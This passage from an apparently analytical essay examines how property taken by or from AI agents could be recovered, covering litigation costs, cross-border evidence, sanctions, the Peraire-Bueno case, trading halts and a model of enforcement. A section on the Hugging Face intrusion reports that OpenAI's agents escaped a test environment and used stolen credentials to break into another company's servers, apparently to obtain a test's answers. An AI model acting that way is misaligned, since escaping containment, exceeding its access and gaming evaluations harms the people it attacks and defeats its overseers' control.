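where L is the loss, P the chance of collecting anything, f the share of the loss collected when the claim succeeds, and C the cost of the claim. The smallest loss worth suing over is therefore C/(Pf).

Legal costs vary, but the guideline rate judges used for a senior solicitor doing heavy commercial work in London was £566 an hour in 2025. A hundred hours at that rate cost £56,600, before fees for a barrister, a tracing expert or the court. Suppose a claim costs £60,000, has a 40% chance of success and recovers 60% of the loss if it succeeds. The expected recovery is 24% of the loss, so the claim breaks even at a loss of £250,000.

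A victim can reduce this by stopping early. Suppose the freezing and disclosure orders cost £25,000 and have a 50% chance of leading to someone worth suing. The victim spends the other £35,000 only if the orders lead to such a person, and then has an 80% chance of success. The overall chance is still 40%, but the average cost falls to £42,500 and the break-even loss to about £177,000. On either figure, nobody would sue over a loss of £10,000. England's small claims procedure costs only a few hundred pounds to start, but it is little use against someone with no known name or address.

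Agents make this gap more serious because they can take a little from each of many owners, none of whom loses enough to justify suing. The owners could combine their claims to spread the cost, but they would first have to find out that the same person had robbed them all. Insurers are better placed to do this because they can collect claims from many customers and use what they learn in one case in the next.

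In England and Wales, victims who want an exchange to name its customer must currently prepare a claim against persons unknown first. The Law Commission's *Digital assets and electronic trade documents in private international law* proposes a free-standing order that would let them go straight to the exchange. The Commission, which advises the British government on law reform, consulted on the idea in 2025 and planned a final report for 2026.

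*The Law Commission's Proposed Free-Standing Information Order* (Takahashi, 2025) examines the four conditions for the proposed order. The order must be necessary, the victim must have a seriously arguable case and a link to England and Wales, and there must be no other court where the victim could reasonably apply. If the order reduced the cost of a whole claim from £60,000 to £40,000, the break-even loss in the first example would fall from £250,000 to about £167,000, which is still more than most individuals lose in a theft.

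### Lawyers in place of arms

When a claim is large enough and someone defends it, the production-appropriation models also apply to the lawsuit. Skaperdas and Vaidya treat litigation as a contest too. Courts may therefore replace spending on arms with spending on lawyers and evidence, leaving some of the waste.

If a dispute is over 100 and each side's chance of winning equals its share of total legal spending, each side spends 25, just as it would on arms. Courts improve on this when they give weight to who is right. In an illustration of this, let θ (theta) measure the strength of the owner's case, so that the owner wins with probability

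p = θg1 / (θg1 + (1 − θ)g2)

where g1 is the owner's legal spending and g2 the taker's. Each side then spends θ(1 − θ) × 100. When θ is 0.5, the merits don't favour either side and the result is 25 again. When θ is 0.9, each spends 9, the owner wins nine times in ten, and the owner's average gain after costs is 81. Clear ownership records thus protect property twice, by making the owner more likely to win and by making the lawsuit cheaper.

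Making the loser pay can increase spending. If the loser has to repay 40% of the winner's costs in an evenly balanced dispute, each side spends about 42 instead of 25, because it may recover some of what it spends. Cheaper legal work doesn't necessarily reduce spending either. If AI halved the price of legal work for both sides, each would buy twice as much and still spend 25. The main benefit would be a lower fixed cost of starting a claim, which would allow people to sue over smaller losses.

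Robson and Skaperdas, in *Costly Enforcement of Property Rights and the Coase Theorem*, find that parties with unclear rights incur enforcement costs whether they settle out of court or litigate. Going to court can leave both better off in the long run, because a decision today saves them from fighting over the same property again. This benefit should matter more for agents that deal with each other repeatedly than for a single theft by a stranger.

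Hafer and Simpson argue in *Effective Property Rights and Legal Conflict* that even where a state has clear rules and plenty of power to enforce them, conflict determines who effectively owns what, because courts are not omniscient and people must assert their rights through litigation. For the security share σ, this means that court protection is worth less to an owner than the written law suggests, by at least the cost of litigating.

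Most claims against persons unknown go unanswered, so they are not contests of this kind. The victim still has to pay for evidence and lawyers, while a thief who ignores the case spends nothing.

### Evidence from another country

The exchange or host that knows the thief's name is often abroad. Since 2022, a rule called Gateway 25 has let English courts consider requests to make foreign companies disclose information if the victim intends to sue in England. But an English judge can't send officers into an office in the Seychelles. Takahashi expects a foreign exchange to comply only if it worries about its reputation or has business or assets in England that a court could reach. Revealing a customer's name may also break the law in the exchange's country, and he argues that judges should refuse to make an order where that risk is real.

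Regulators can unintentionally weaken courts' leverage over an exchange by pushing it out of a country, because an exchange with no business there has less reason to obey the country's courts. HTX, the exchange that took over Huobi's business, has left the UK after legal pressure from the Financial Conduct Authority, according to Law360's *Binance and HTX Signal Regulatory Enforcement Priorities*.

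Police and prosecutors have stronger powers than private claimants. They traditionally get records from abroad through mutual legal assistance. A prosecutor sends a request to a central authority at home, which passes it to its counterpart abroad. Officials there check it and usually ask a local court to order the company to hand over the records, which go back the same way. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Barack Obama estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. A host that keeps logs for 30 days will have deleted them by then unless somebody asked it to preserve them.

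Two newer systems let authorities deal directly with companies abroad.

| Route | Who can use it | Time | Large states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Police and prosecutors, usually under a treaty | Often many months | Membership varies by treaty; the US has agreements with China and Russia, but either can refuse |
| US CLOUD Act agreements | Authorities in the US and partner countries, including the UK and Australia | Set by each order | China, India and Russia, among many others |
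| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Authorities in EU countries except Denmark | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | All non-EU states, though companies serving EU customers must comply |

Britain's agreement under the 2018 US CLOUD Act took effect in October 2022, and Australia's in January 2024. Both cover only serious crimes, and British authorities can't use theirs to target Americans or people in the United States. If an American's agent robbed someone in London, the British police would generally have to use mutual legal assistance instead.

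The e-Evidence Regulation covers hosting and communications companies but excludes financial services. So it should help the police find out who rented a server, but it probably won't make a cryptocurrency exchange say who owned an account. The police would need a slower route for that, even within the EU.

Victims can't use any of these routes themselves, so a victim whose case the police don't pursue has to rely on civil procedure. Section 1782, a US law, lets people who are involved in a foreign lawsuit, or seriously planning one, ask American courts for evidence from companies in the US. The Hague Evidence Convention also helps courts obtain evidence abroad, but Takahashi doubts that it applies when a victim doesn't yet know which country to sue in.

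### Enforcing the judgment

A victim who wins in court may need to collect from property in another country. The Hague Convention of 2019 requires member states to recognise many of each other's civil judgments. It took effect between the EU (except Denmark) and Ukraine in September 2023 and for the UK in July 2025. The United States and Russia have signed but not ratified it, and China, India and Japan have not signed. The Convention sets no deadline for enforcing a judgment.

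The Convention is less useful for recovering stolen tokens than its membership suggests. It doesn't cover freezing orders, because it excludes temporary measures. It also requires a connection between the case and the court's country. The most obvious connection for theft applies only to the loss of tangible property, which excludes tokens. Another applies if the defendant lived in the court's country, but a foreign thief did not. The victim might still succeed if the thief argued the case without objecting to the court's jurisdiction, which a thief has little reason to do. A state may also refuse to enforce a judgment if the defendant did not get proper notice, and foreign judges have yet to settle whether sending a token to the defendant's wallet is enough.

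Suing where the thief lives is often safer, if the victim can find out where that is and the courts there are fair and affordable. Countries outside the Convention may still enforce foreign judgments under their own law. New York does this for many judgments that award money.

Even property that the authorities have seized may not go back to its owners. British police seized bitcoin, now worth more than £5 billion, that was linked to a fraud in China. In October 2026 a London court ruled that Chinese law determines whether the victims can claim a share, as Law360's *Chinese Law To Govern Fraud Victims' £5B Bitcoin Claim* reports. The ruling made it more likely that the UK will keep the money.

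### Sanctions and software without an owner

Governments can act against people who are unlikely ever to appear in court. The US Treasury can sanction a foreign person without first winning a lawsuit, and everyone in the United States must then block that person's property and stop dealing with them. Many foreign exchanges comply too, because they need access to American banks. Sanctions can therefore have some of the effects of a judgment against a thief in a hostile country, but they do not by themselves give the victim anything.

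Prosecutors can ask a court to seize the property instead of suing the thief. Both approaches were used after the theft of more than $6 billion from Binance on 29 October 2026, which US authorities blame on North Korean military hackers. Stone (2026) reports in *Binance Hack Money* that authorities and private companies had frozen $2.7 billion by mid-November. US courts had approved seizing or blocking $1.2 billion of this, but nobody had got any money back.

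Binance obtained its own freezing order from a court in Abu Dhabi. *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto* (Malinga, 2026) reports that the order covers up to $6.5 billion in assets, which is the order's limit and not the amount frozen. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *DeFi Accountability Issues Exposed By Binance Hack* warn that decentralised exchanges and similar programs can put stolen assets beyond the reach of such orders.

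A dispute over Tornado Cash, the mixing program that LCX's thieves used, showed the limit of sanctions. The program accepts deposits of fixed sizes, such as 1, 10 or 100 ether, into common pools. Someone with 500 ether can make five deposits of 100 and later withdraw them to a new address. Because many people deposit the same amounts, outsiders struggle to match a withdrawal to a deposit. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to change or remove the main programs.

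The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, which made it illegal for Americans to use, even for lawful purposes. Six users sued. A district court deferred to the Treasury's own broad definition of property and ruled against them. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi reversed that ruling in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* on 26 November 2024, as BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* explains. The law lets the president block foreign property. According to 600 Camp's *What is “property”?* (2024), the judges held that property must be capable of being owned, and that nobody could own programs that nobody could change, remove or stop others from using. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

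The ruling does not give software general immunity. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) distinguishes these programs from ones whose operators can still update or disconnect them. The Treasury can still sanction people and the tokens they own. A stolen token is still somebody's property after it passes through Tornado Cash.

The reasoning could nevertheless matter for agents whose developers give up control of them. If nobody can own or control such an agent's program, the Treasury may be unable to block the program under this law. It could more easily block the agent's tokens, but it would have to show that a foreign person or country had an interest in them. That would be hard if the agent had taken the tokens from an American and had no principal. *Van Loon* did not consider agents, and Congress could change the law.

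### One theft in four countries

Suppose an agent takes ether worth £300,000 from a company in London. The agent runs on a server in Virginia and sends the ether to an exchange in the Seychelles. The agent's principal lives in Russia and has already withdrawn £120,000 from the exchange. The company spends £60,000 on the case, and the exchange chooses to cooperate.

| Stage | Country | Means | Result |
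|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the account and name its holder | Seychelles | English freezing and disclosure orders, sent by email | £180,000 frozen; the exchange names the principal |
| Confirm who ran the agent | United States | British police order under the CLOUD Act agreement | The host's records point to the same person |
| Obtain judgment | England | Summary judgment, after about ten weeks if it is as quick as in Jones's case | Court awards £300,000 |
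| Collect at the exchange | Seychelles | The exchange's cooperation | £180,000 paid |
| Collect the rest | Russia | No treaty that requires Russia to enforce the judgment | The case stops, with £120,000 unpaid |

After costs, the company has £120,000, the principal has £120,000, and the lawyers and experts have £60,000. The principal has been identified but cannot be reached. Even if every victim were certain to get this far, the theft would still be profitable, because the principal could lose only what remains at the exchange.

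The case would also have stopped at the first stage if the exchange had ignored both orders, as Huobi ignored the one for information. The company would then have recovered nothing and lost its £60,000. With an even chance of cooperation, the expected recovery is £90,000, only £30,000 more than the cost.

If the principal lived in France instead, the London company could sue there once it knew the principal's name. A French court could order payment of the full £300,000 and enforce the order against the principal's home, salary and bank accounts.

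## When agents act faster than enforcers

A victim in London can wait two years for a French court to act against a thief who lives in France, because the thief's home and salary will still be there. But even a week is too long if the thief can empty an account at a foreign exchange tonight. Agents make the second situation more common because they can find, take and move property faster than a person can read a complaint.

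| Event | Time | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A broker's software checks an order before sending it | Well under a second | Prevention |
| Two brothers gain $25 million from trading bots | About 12 seconds | Disputed taking |
| US exchanges pause a stock whose price stays at its limit | 15 seconds | Prevention |
| Tether completes a freeze that it has started | 44 minutes in one case | Redress |
| An exchange rules on a request to cancel a trade | Usually within an hour of the trade | Redress |
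| A cloud host waits for a customer to answer an abuse report | 24 hours | Prevention of further takings |
| OpenAI's agents intrude on Hugging Face | About two and a half days | Taking |
| A bank decides a credit card dispute | Up to 90 days | Redress |
| California sues OpenAI after the company discloses the intrusion | 118 days | Redress |
| A New York court blocks the account of LCX's thieves | 146 days after the theft | Redress |
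| The United States answers a foreign request for evidence | About ten months on average in 2013 | Redress |
| The criminal case against the two brothers ends | More than three and a half years | Redress, which failed |

### What can happen during the delay

Delay alone does little to weaken a penalty against a principal who stays solvent and within the court's reach. In the earlier example, a taking that gains 100 and creates a debt of 300 breaks even when the chance of being caught is one third. If the penalty arrives after 3.6 years and the principal discounts the future at 10% a year, the break-even chance rises to 47%. If the court also adds simple interest to the whole debt at 9% a year, the rate New York applies to many judgments, the break-even chance falls back to 35%.

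Delay does more harm when the money can move. Suppose a thief moves stolen tokens to a new address every m minutes, and investigators start L minutes late and need f minutes to trace each move. They catch up only if f is smaller than m, and it takes them

L × f / (m − f)

minutes. If they start an hour late, need 20 minutes per move, and the thief moves the tokens every 30 minutes, they catch up after two hours. If the thief moves the tokens every 15 minutes, they never do. An agent can move tokens every few seconds, so investigators usually have to wait until it stops or reaches a company that can freeze the money.

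During a delay, evidence can also disappear and the agent can keep taking money. An agent that takes $100 a minute will have taken $144,000 by the time a host's 24-hour notice expires. Pausing the agent after five minutes would limit the loss to $500, even if nobody ever found the principal.

### United States v. Peraire-Bueno

Trading bots were competing at this speed on Ethereum before AI agents arrived. The network adds a block of transactions to its ledger about every 12 seconds. Most transactions first wait in a public pool, and whoever assembles the next block has an incentive to choose those with the highest fees, as *The Great MEV Heist* (2024) explains.

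The order of transactions matters because each purchase of a token raises the price for the next buyer. In a sandwich attack, a bot detects that someone is about to buy a token and pays to have its own purchase processed first. The other buyer's purchase pushes the price up further, and the bot sells at once. If the bot bought at $100 and the price is now $105, it keeps most of the difference, while the other buyer has paid more than they would have without the attack.

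Participants called validators propose the blocks. Most use MEV-Boost, a program that lets specialists assemble blocks for them. An intermediary called a relay hides a block's contents until the validator has signed for it, so that the validator can't rearrange the trades inside.

Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran validators. In April 2023 they offered trades that looked profitable to sandwich, and bots committed large sums to buying thinly traded tokens ahead of those trades. When one of their validators was due to propose a block, the brothers used it to exploit a bug in the relay and see the block's contents early. They then replaced their promised purchases with sales. The bots had spent about $25 million on tokens they could no longer resell at anything near that price.

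Prosecutors announced charges 13 months later, in May 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* alleged that the brothers had planned the scheme for months, set up shell companies and refused requests to return the money. The bots belonged to three trading operations, but only one alleged victim came forward, according to *Judge Acquits Crypto Trading Brothers of Alleged Theft of $25 Million* (Pearl, 2026).

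The charge closest to theft was a count under the National Stolen Property Act. The brothers argued that cryptocurrency is not property under that law. Prosecutors dropped the count in May 2025, before it reached a jury (Lee, 2025, *After Taking $25M from Ethereum Blockchain Peraire Bueno Count 4 Dropped*). That left wire fraud and two conspiracy charges. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement capable of influencing the person or system that receives it.

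The brothers had made no direct statement to the bots' owners. The prosecutors' main theory was that anyone who runs a validator implicitly promises to behave as an honest one. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group for decentralised finance, objected in a brief that validators do not agree to any terms of use, and that Ethereum relies on financial incentives to guide them. It argued that prosecutors were inventing rules after the event that lawmakers should have written beforehand. Coin Center (2025), another advocacy group, also filed a brief against the theory. According to ForkLog, a prosecutor answered in closing arguments that there may be no specific law on blockchain fraud, but people cannot lie for personal gain on Ethereum any more than they can by phone.

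Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 because the jurors could not agree after a three-week trial and three days of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). She acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026. Prosecutors generally cannot appeal an acquittal of this kind, so the criminal case is over.

Clarke found no material misrepresentation. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the brothers' validator had sent the relay some false values, but that these did not affect what the relay did. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) quotes Clarke's description of Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg, who exploited the cryptocurrency exchange Mango Markets in 2022. A court overturned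 the charges against him in 2025 on similar grounds.

Clarke's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and it doesn't mean that American courts allow bots to take whatever they can. She wrote that she was not deciding whether the conduct was right, or "even whether it violated uncharged crimes", as The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports. No court decided whether the conduct broke hacking law or whether the tokens were stolen property.

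The decision does show that fraud law fits dealings between programs poorly. Fraud requires a lie, and programs can exploit each other without anyone stating anything false. The authorities identified and arrested the brothers, who lived in the United States, and wealth was not the problem either. A would-be taker therefore also has to consider the chance that a court will find the conduct lawful. As in *Quoine*, the law did not protect the owners of the losing programs, at least in the criminal case. The people whom sandwich bots trade against are in much the same position.

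Clarke also noted that the trades did not take place on a regulated market with rules against this conduct. Under such rules, an action can count as a statement. Some courts have treated spoofing (placing orders while secretly planning to cancel them) as fraud, but the DeFi Education Fund points out that the exchanges in those cases had binding rules against it, which traders had accepted. A marketplace for agents could likewise define in its terms what promise an order or a signature represents.

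### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 AI agents took data from Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, and it soon became public whose agents they were. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers, using stolen credentials among other means (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

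State governments reacted within weeks. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August, and California served its own on 30 September and sued on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes the complaint and the two companies' accounts of the intrusion. None of California's allegations has yet been tried.

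| Subject | OpenAI's or Hugging Face's account | California's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | OpenAI: experimental models compromised parts of its own research systems and of Hugging Face's | About 700 agents attacked for roughly two and a half days |
| Harm | Hugging Face: the agents wanted the answers to a cybersecurity test and accessed five customer datasets | OpenAI endangered the public |
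| Cause | OpenAI: every major AI lab has identified the same problem | OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and ignored earlier warning signs |
| Other incidents | OpenAI: it has notified affected organisations and published a technical report and an independent one | OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control but made only 27 public |
| Cooperation | OpenAI: it has engaged constructively with the state | OpenAI answered subpoenas with little beyond public information |

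OpenAI also said the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data, given what Hugging Face found. If all 700 agents worked throughout the two and a half days, they put in 42,000 hours, or about 21 years of full-time work for one person.

California relies on its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". Foreseeability matters because California alleges that OpenAI took too few precautions and misled the public about them, not that it told its agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out" one company, and it listed the safeguards it had added since July (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

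The state wants court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. Courts have some freedom in counting violations, so the total could be much higher. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably protect other companies more than the penalties would.

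The four-month delay between disclosure and lawsuit did the state little harm here, because OpenAI is solvent, has offices in San Francisco and cannot easily vanish. The delay would matter more if further incidents occurred in the meantime or records from the test systems disappeared. The speed of the response also depended on OpenAI reporting the intrusion. Companies may report less if they expect to be sued, unless courts punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

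The case is only indirect evidence about property among agents. The victim was a company, not another agent, the defendant was easy to find, and a state attorney general took up the matter. An agent's owner who loses $500 to an unknown program has none of these advantages.

### Halting and cancelling trades

Stock exchanges have dealt with fast programs for longer than most enforcers have, and now act in seconds. Under the American Limit Up-Limit Down system, every stock has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either way for most large companies and 10% for most smaller ones. Exchanges reject trades outside the band. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes.

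A fall in the whole market triggers a separate halt. All trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, trading ends for the day. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020.

Even a short pause can help. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, share prices and stock-index futures plunged within minutes. At 2:45 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in the main futures contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the contract began to recover. But many individual shares kept falling on other exchanges, some to a penny, so a pause in one market does not necessarily protect the others.

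Exchanges later repaired some of the damage by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Anyone who had sold at 59% below the earlier price got nothing back. Cancellation can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a trader buys shares for $50 during a crash and resells them for $95. If the exchange cancels only the purchase after the price has returned to $100, the trader has to buy replacement shares to cover the sale and loses $5 on each.

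Rules made in advance reduce such arguments. An American trader normally has 30 minutes to ask an exchange to cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade, and officials usually decide within another 30. Outside regular hours, the price must have been wrong by at least 20% for a stock worth up to $25, 10% for one worth up to $50, and 6% for one worth more. Under a rule like this, Quoine could have cancelled trades at 250 times the market price without losing in court.

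During regular hours, American exchanges now mostly prevent mispriced trades instead of cancelling them afterwards. Since October 2022, a trade inside the price band generally stands, even if one side regrets it, because the band should have blocked any absurd price. The exchanges can still cancel trades when the bands fail. On 3 June 2024, a software fault let Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares, worth more than $600,000 each, trade at $185.10, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled those trades the same day.

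All these rules concern prices, so an agent that empties a wallet without trading would not trigger them. But a wallet provider could use a similar rule to pause withdrawals when, say, 5% of a customer's money leaves within five minutes.

### Checks, waiting periods and deposits

A program can also lose its owner's money without anyone attacking it. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital switched on faulty software, which sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, because the prices of the others had not moved far enough.

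A 2010 American rule already required brokers to prevent this. A broker's systems must check every order before it reaches an exchange, and reject orders that exceed a preset financial limit or look like mistakes. The broker, not the customer, must control these checks. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million in 2013 because its checks were inadequate. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture would apply a similar idea to agents in general by checking each significant action against the agent's registered permissions.

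Such checks work only for rules that software can evaluate, such as a $200 payment limit or a list of approved addresses. Disputes over taking often depend on whether the owner of an account consented or whether a seller intends to deliver, which software can't reliably determine.

A waiting period gives people time to decide cases that a program can't. American share trades settle one business day after they are made, so an exchange can usually cancel a trade before the shares and money change hands. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

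Waiting periods can work on blockchains as well. In June 2016 somebody exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum, and drained about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million. The fund's code kept the attacker from withdrawing it for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers and users time to agree on a change to the network that returned the ether to investors in July. Some users objected to rewriting the ledger and continued the original version as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. Without the waiting period, the ether could have passed to many innocent holders before anyone voted.

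Delay has its own risks, however. Until a trade settles, either side may go bankrupt, which is one reason regulators shortened the American settlement period from two days to one in 2024. Thieves can also avoid a delay by selling their claim. Some networks built on Ethereum hold withdrawals for about a week, but dealers will pay the customer immediately for a fee. For the delay to stop a thief, those dealers would have to refuse suspicious claims or bear the loss.

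Deposits work without a waiting period or a named defendant. An Ethereum validator deposits 32 ether, and the network automatically takes part of it if the validator signs two conflicting blocks. In April 2023 the initial penalty was one ether, or about $1,800, and the full deposit was worth about $58,000. The brothers gained more than 400 times the full deposit, so even losing all of it would not have deterred them.

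Raising the deposit to $25 million would have been impractical, because Ethereum had more than 500,000 validators at the time and together they would have needed over $12 trillion. As with Werbach's bonds, a smaller deposit may be enough if somebody limits what an agent can take before the next check, for example to $1,000 an hour. In the Peraire-Bueno case, the relay software's developers fixed the bug within days, which did more to prevent a repeat than the deposit or the prosecution.

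### Wrongful blocks and slower trade

Every check that stops thieves also stops some honest agents. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is a theft, the average theft is $1,000, and a check stops 99% of thefts but wrongly blocks 0.5% of honest payments. In a million payments, it would stop 99 thefts, saving $99,000, and block about 5,000 honest payments. The check is worth having only if a wrongful block costs less than about $20 on average.

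The cost of a blocked transaction varies greatly. An agent that wants to buy a web page for a cent can try another seller. An agent that must add collateral to a loan before the lender's software sells its owner's assets could lose thousands of dollars within minutes. The second agent needs a fast way to reach someone who can lift the block, and compensation if the block was careless.

Blocking trades in many assets at once can make a market work worse. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds. The pauses made it harder to tell what some funds were worth, because the shares they held had stopped trading too. Someone can also trigger a pause on purpose, such as by pushing a price to its limit to stop a rival from selling. If agents can do this easily, owners will spend resources on causing and avoiding pauses, which is another form of arming.

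A sensible delay grows with the amount at risk. A payment of a few cents for data can go through at once, while a transfer of $10,000 to an address the owner has never used could wait a day unless the owner confirms it. As with a minimum value for registration, the limit for immediate payment has to apply to the total that all of an owner's agents send. A company that handles all the payments can count that total in a fraction of a second, but several companies would have to share their records as quickly as the agents pay.

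## Deciding whether the anarchy model fits a setting

An owner's protection depends on how much all the enforcers achieve together, measured in the models by a single number, the security share σ. For example, a payment company that counts every transfer in a fraction of a second does little for an owner whose agent also holds ether. Four lists help estimate σ.

1. The property that someone could take through the agents, with its value.
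2. Everyone who could take it, marking those with a reachable principal (one whom an enforcer can identify, has power over and can collect from). Registering a company does not protect its agents from an anonymous thief, so the takers' principals matter here, not the owners'.
3. The outsiders who could block a taking of each kind of property, or freeze or return the property afterwards. The owner's own precautions don't belong here, because they count as arming.
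4. How quickly each enforcer acts, next to how quickly a taker could move the property out of its reach. An enforcer who is too slow to freeze something cannot return it, although a later penalty may still deter.

The following approximation, which comes from none of the works cited, turns the lists into an estimate:

σ = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

Here a is the share of takings that enforcement deters, b the share of the remaining attempts that a third party blocks, and c the share of the value still taken that owners get back. Suppose 100 equally valuable takings would happen without enforcement, and a = 0.2, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. Enforcement deters 20, third parties block 16 of the remaining 80, and owners get back a tenth of the value of the other 64. Takers keep 57.6% of the total value, so σ is 0.424.

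The value of a depends on b and c, because people attempt fewer takings when they expect to fail or to lose what they took. In the earlier deterrence example, a taking is profitable if the chance of being caught is below one third, or below about one sixth if payment firms return 61% of the money. If takers' chances of being caught are spread evenly between zero and one half, returning the 61% raises a from 0.33 to 0.67. If nobody blocks any takings, σ then rises from 0.33 to 0.87. Updating c but not a would give a σ of only 0.74.

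Owners and takers can also face different values of c. When a bank refunds a customer from its own funds, the customer has less reason to guard the account, but the thief has just as much reason to attack it. Legal costs give owners more reason to guard their property because they reduce what owners recover overall. The London company in the earlier example recovered 60% of its loss, but only 40% after paying its lawyers and experts. The taker's value of c is better for predicting theft, and the owner's is better for predicting precautions.

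### Three settings

The inputs in this table are illustrative guesses. Each party has resources of 100, and arming is (1 − σ) × 50, as in the earlier two-party model.

| Setting | a | b | c | σ | Arming per party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered company agents in one country | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 2.5 |
| Pseudonymous agents with stablecoin wallets, across borders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.424 | 28.8 |
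| Agents with no reachable principal | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 45 |

A model that assumes anarchy would predict arming of 50 in every row. That is 11% too high for the agents with no reachable principal, 74% too high for the pseudonymous agents, and 20 times the actual level for the company agents. Anarchy is a fair simplification only for the agents with no reachable principal. For the company agents, it would be better to assume perfect security, which ignores arming of only 2.5, though this would reach 4.5 per party with ten parties instead of two.

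Earlier sections supply evidence for some of the inputs.

| Setting and change | σ | Arming per party |
|---|---|---|
| Company agents, a = 0.54 (fall in crime among nine simulated agents when proof was uncertain) | 0.885 | 5.8 |
| Company agents, a = 0 (total crime in the same simulation did not fall) | 0.75 | 12.5 |
| Company agents, c = 0.61 (share frozen in the FBI's domestic cases) | 0.961 | 2.0 |
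| Company agents, c = 0.03 (money the FBI's team froze, as a share of all reported losses) | 0.903 | 4.9 |
| Company agents, a = 0 and c = 0.03 | 0.515 | 24.3 |
| Pseudonymous agents, c = 0.45 (share of the Binance theft frozen by mid-November) | 0.648 | 17.6 |
| Pseudonymous agents, c = 0 (share of the Binance theft returned by then) | 0.36 | 32 |

The FBI and Binance figures are only rough substitutes for c, partly because frozen money is not always returned. There is no usable figure for b, because nobody has published how often third parties block attempts to take agents' property.

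The company agents stay ahead of the original pseudonymous setting in every row. But with a = 0 and c = 0.03, they fall behind pseudonymous agents whose stolen tokens are frozen as successfully as Binance's were. This could happen if the people robbing the companies were strangers abroad whom no penalty deterred. The agents with no reachable principal stay last throughout, but their position depends on b. If a wallet provider blocked nine takings in ten, σ would be 0.9 and arming would be only 5, even though nobody could punish a thief.

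Because the formula multiplies the three remaining shares, the same improvement reduces arming most where enforcement is already strongest. Raising a from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the company agents' arming, while raising b from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts it by a fifth. In practice, the last few takers may be much harder to deter than the first.

### What Ethereum trading bots bid away

Trading bots on Ethereum, like those that lost $25 million in the Peraire-Bueno case, allow a rough check on the low estimates of σ. They compete for profits that no court or police force assigns to any of them, and the blockchain records what the winners pay. A bot sends its trades to a block builder, who assembles the next block, and offers a payment to include them.

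In *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions*, Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026) examined 2.2 million such transactions from September 2024 to August 2025. The bots made $168.5 million and paid builders $101.3 million of it, or 60%.

| Type of trade | Profit before payment | Average share paid per trade | Share of total profit paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich attack | $66.5 million | 95% | 87% |
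| Naked arbitrage (using an existing price difference) | $52.6 million | 67% | 35% |
| Backrun (trading just after a user has moved the price) | $28.2 million | 76% | 65% |
| Liquidation (buying a borrower's collateral at a discount) | $21.2 million | 68% | 33% |

The last column is lower because bots kept a much larger share of a few very large profits. Sandwich attacks are easy to copy, so competition leaves the winning bot little profit.

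Another set of bots trades between Ethereum and ordinary cryptocurrency exchanges. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 19 of them made $233.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025. They paid builders about 61% of that. However, the two largest, Wintermute and SCP, each had its own builder and passed nearly 90% of its revenue to it, so part of the money stayed within the same business. Without these two, the share is 43%.

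If σ is 0.1, the model predicts that two parties would spend 45% of their resources on arming, three would spend 60% and five would spend 72%. The measured totals of 43% to 61% roughly match the predictions for two or three parties. This only weakly supports the model, because nobody chose the number of parties in advance and ordinary auction theory also predicts high bids when several bidders want the same thing.

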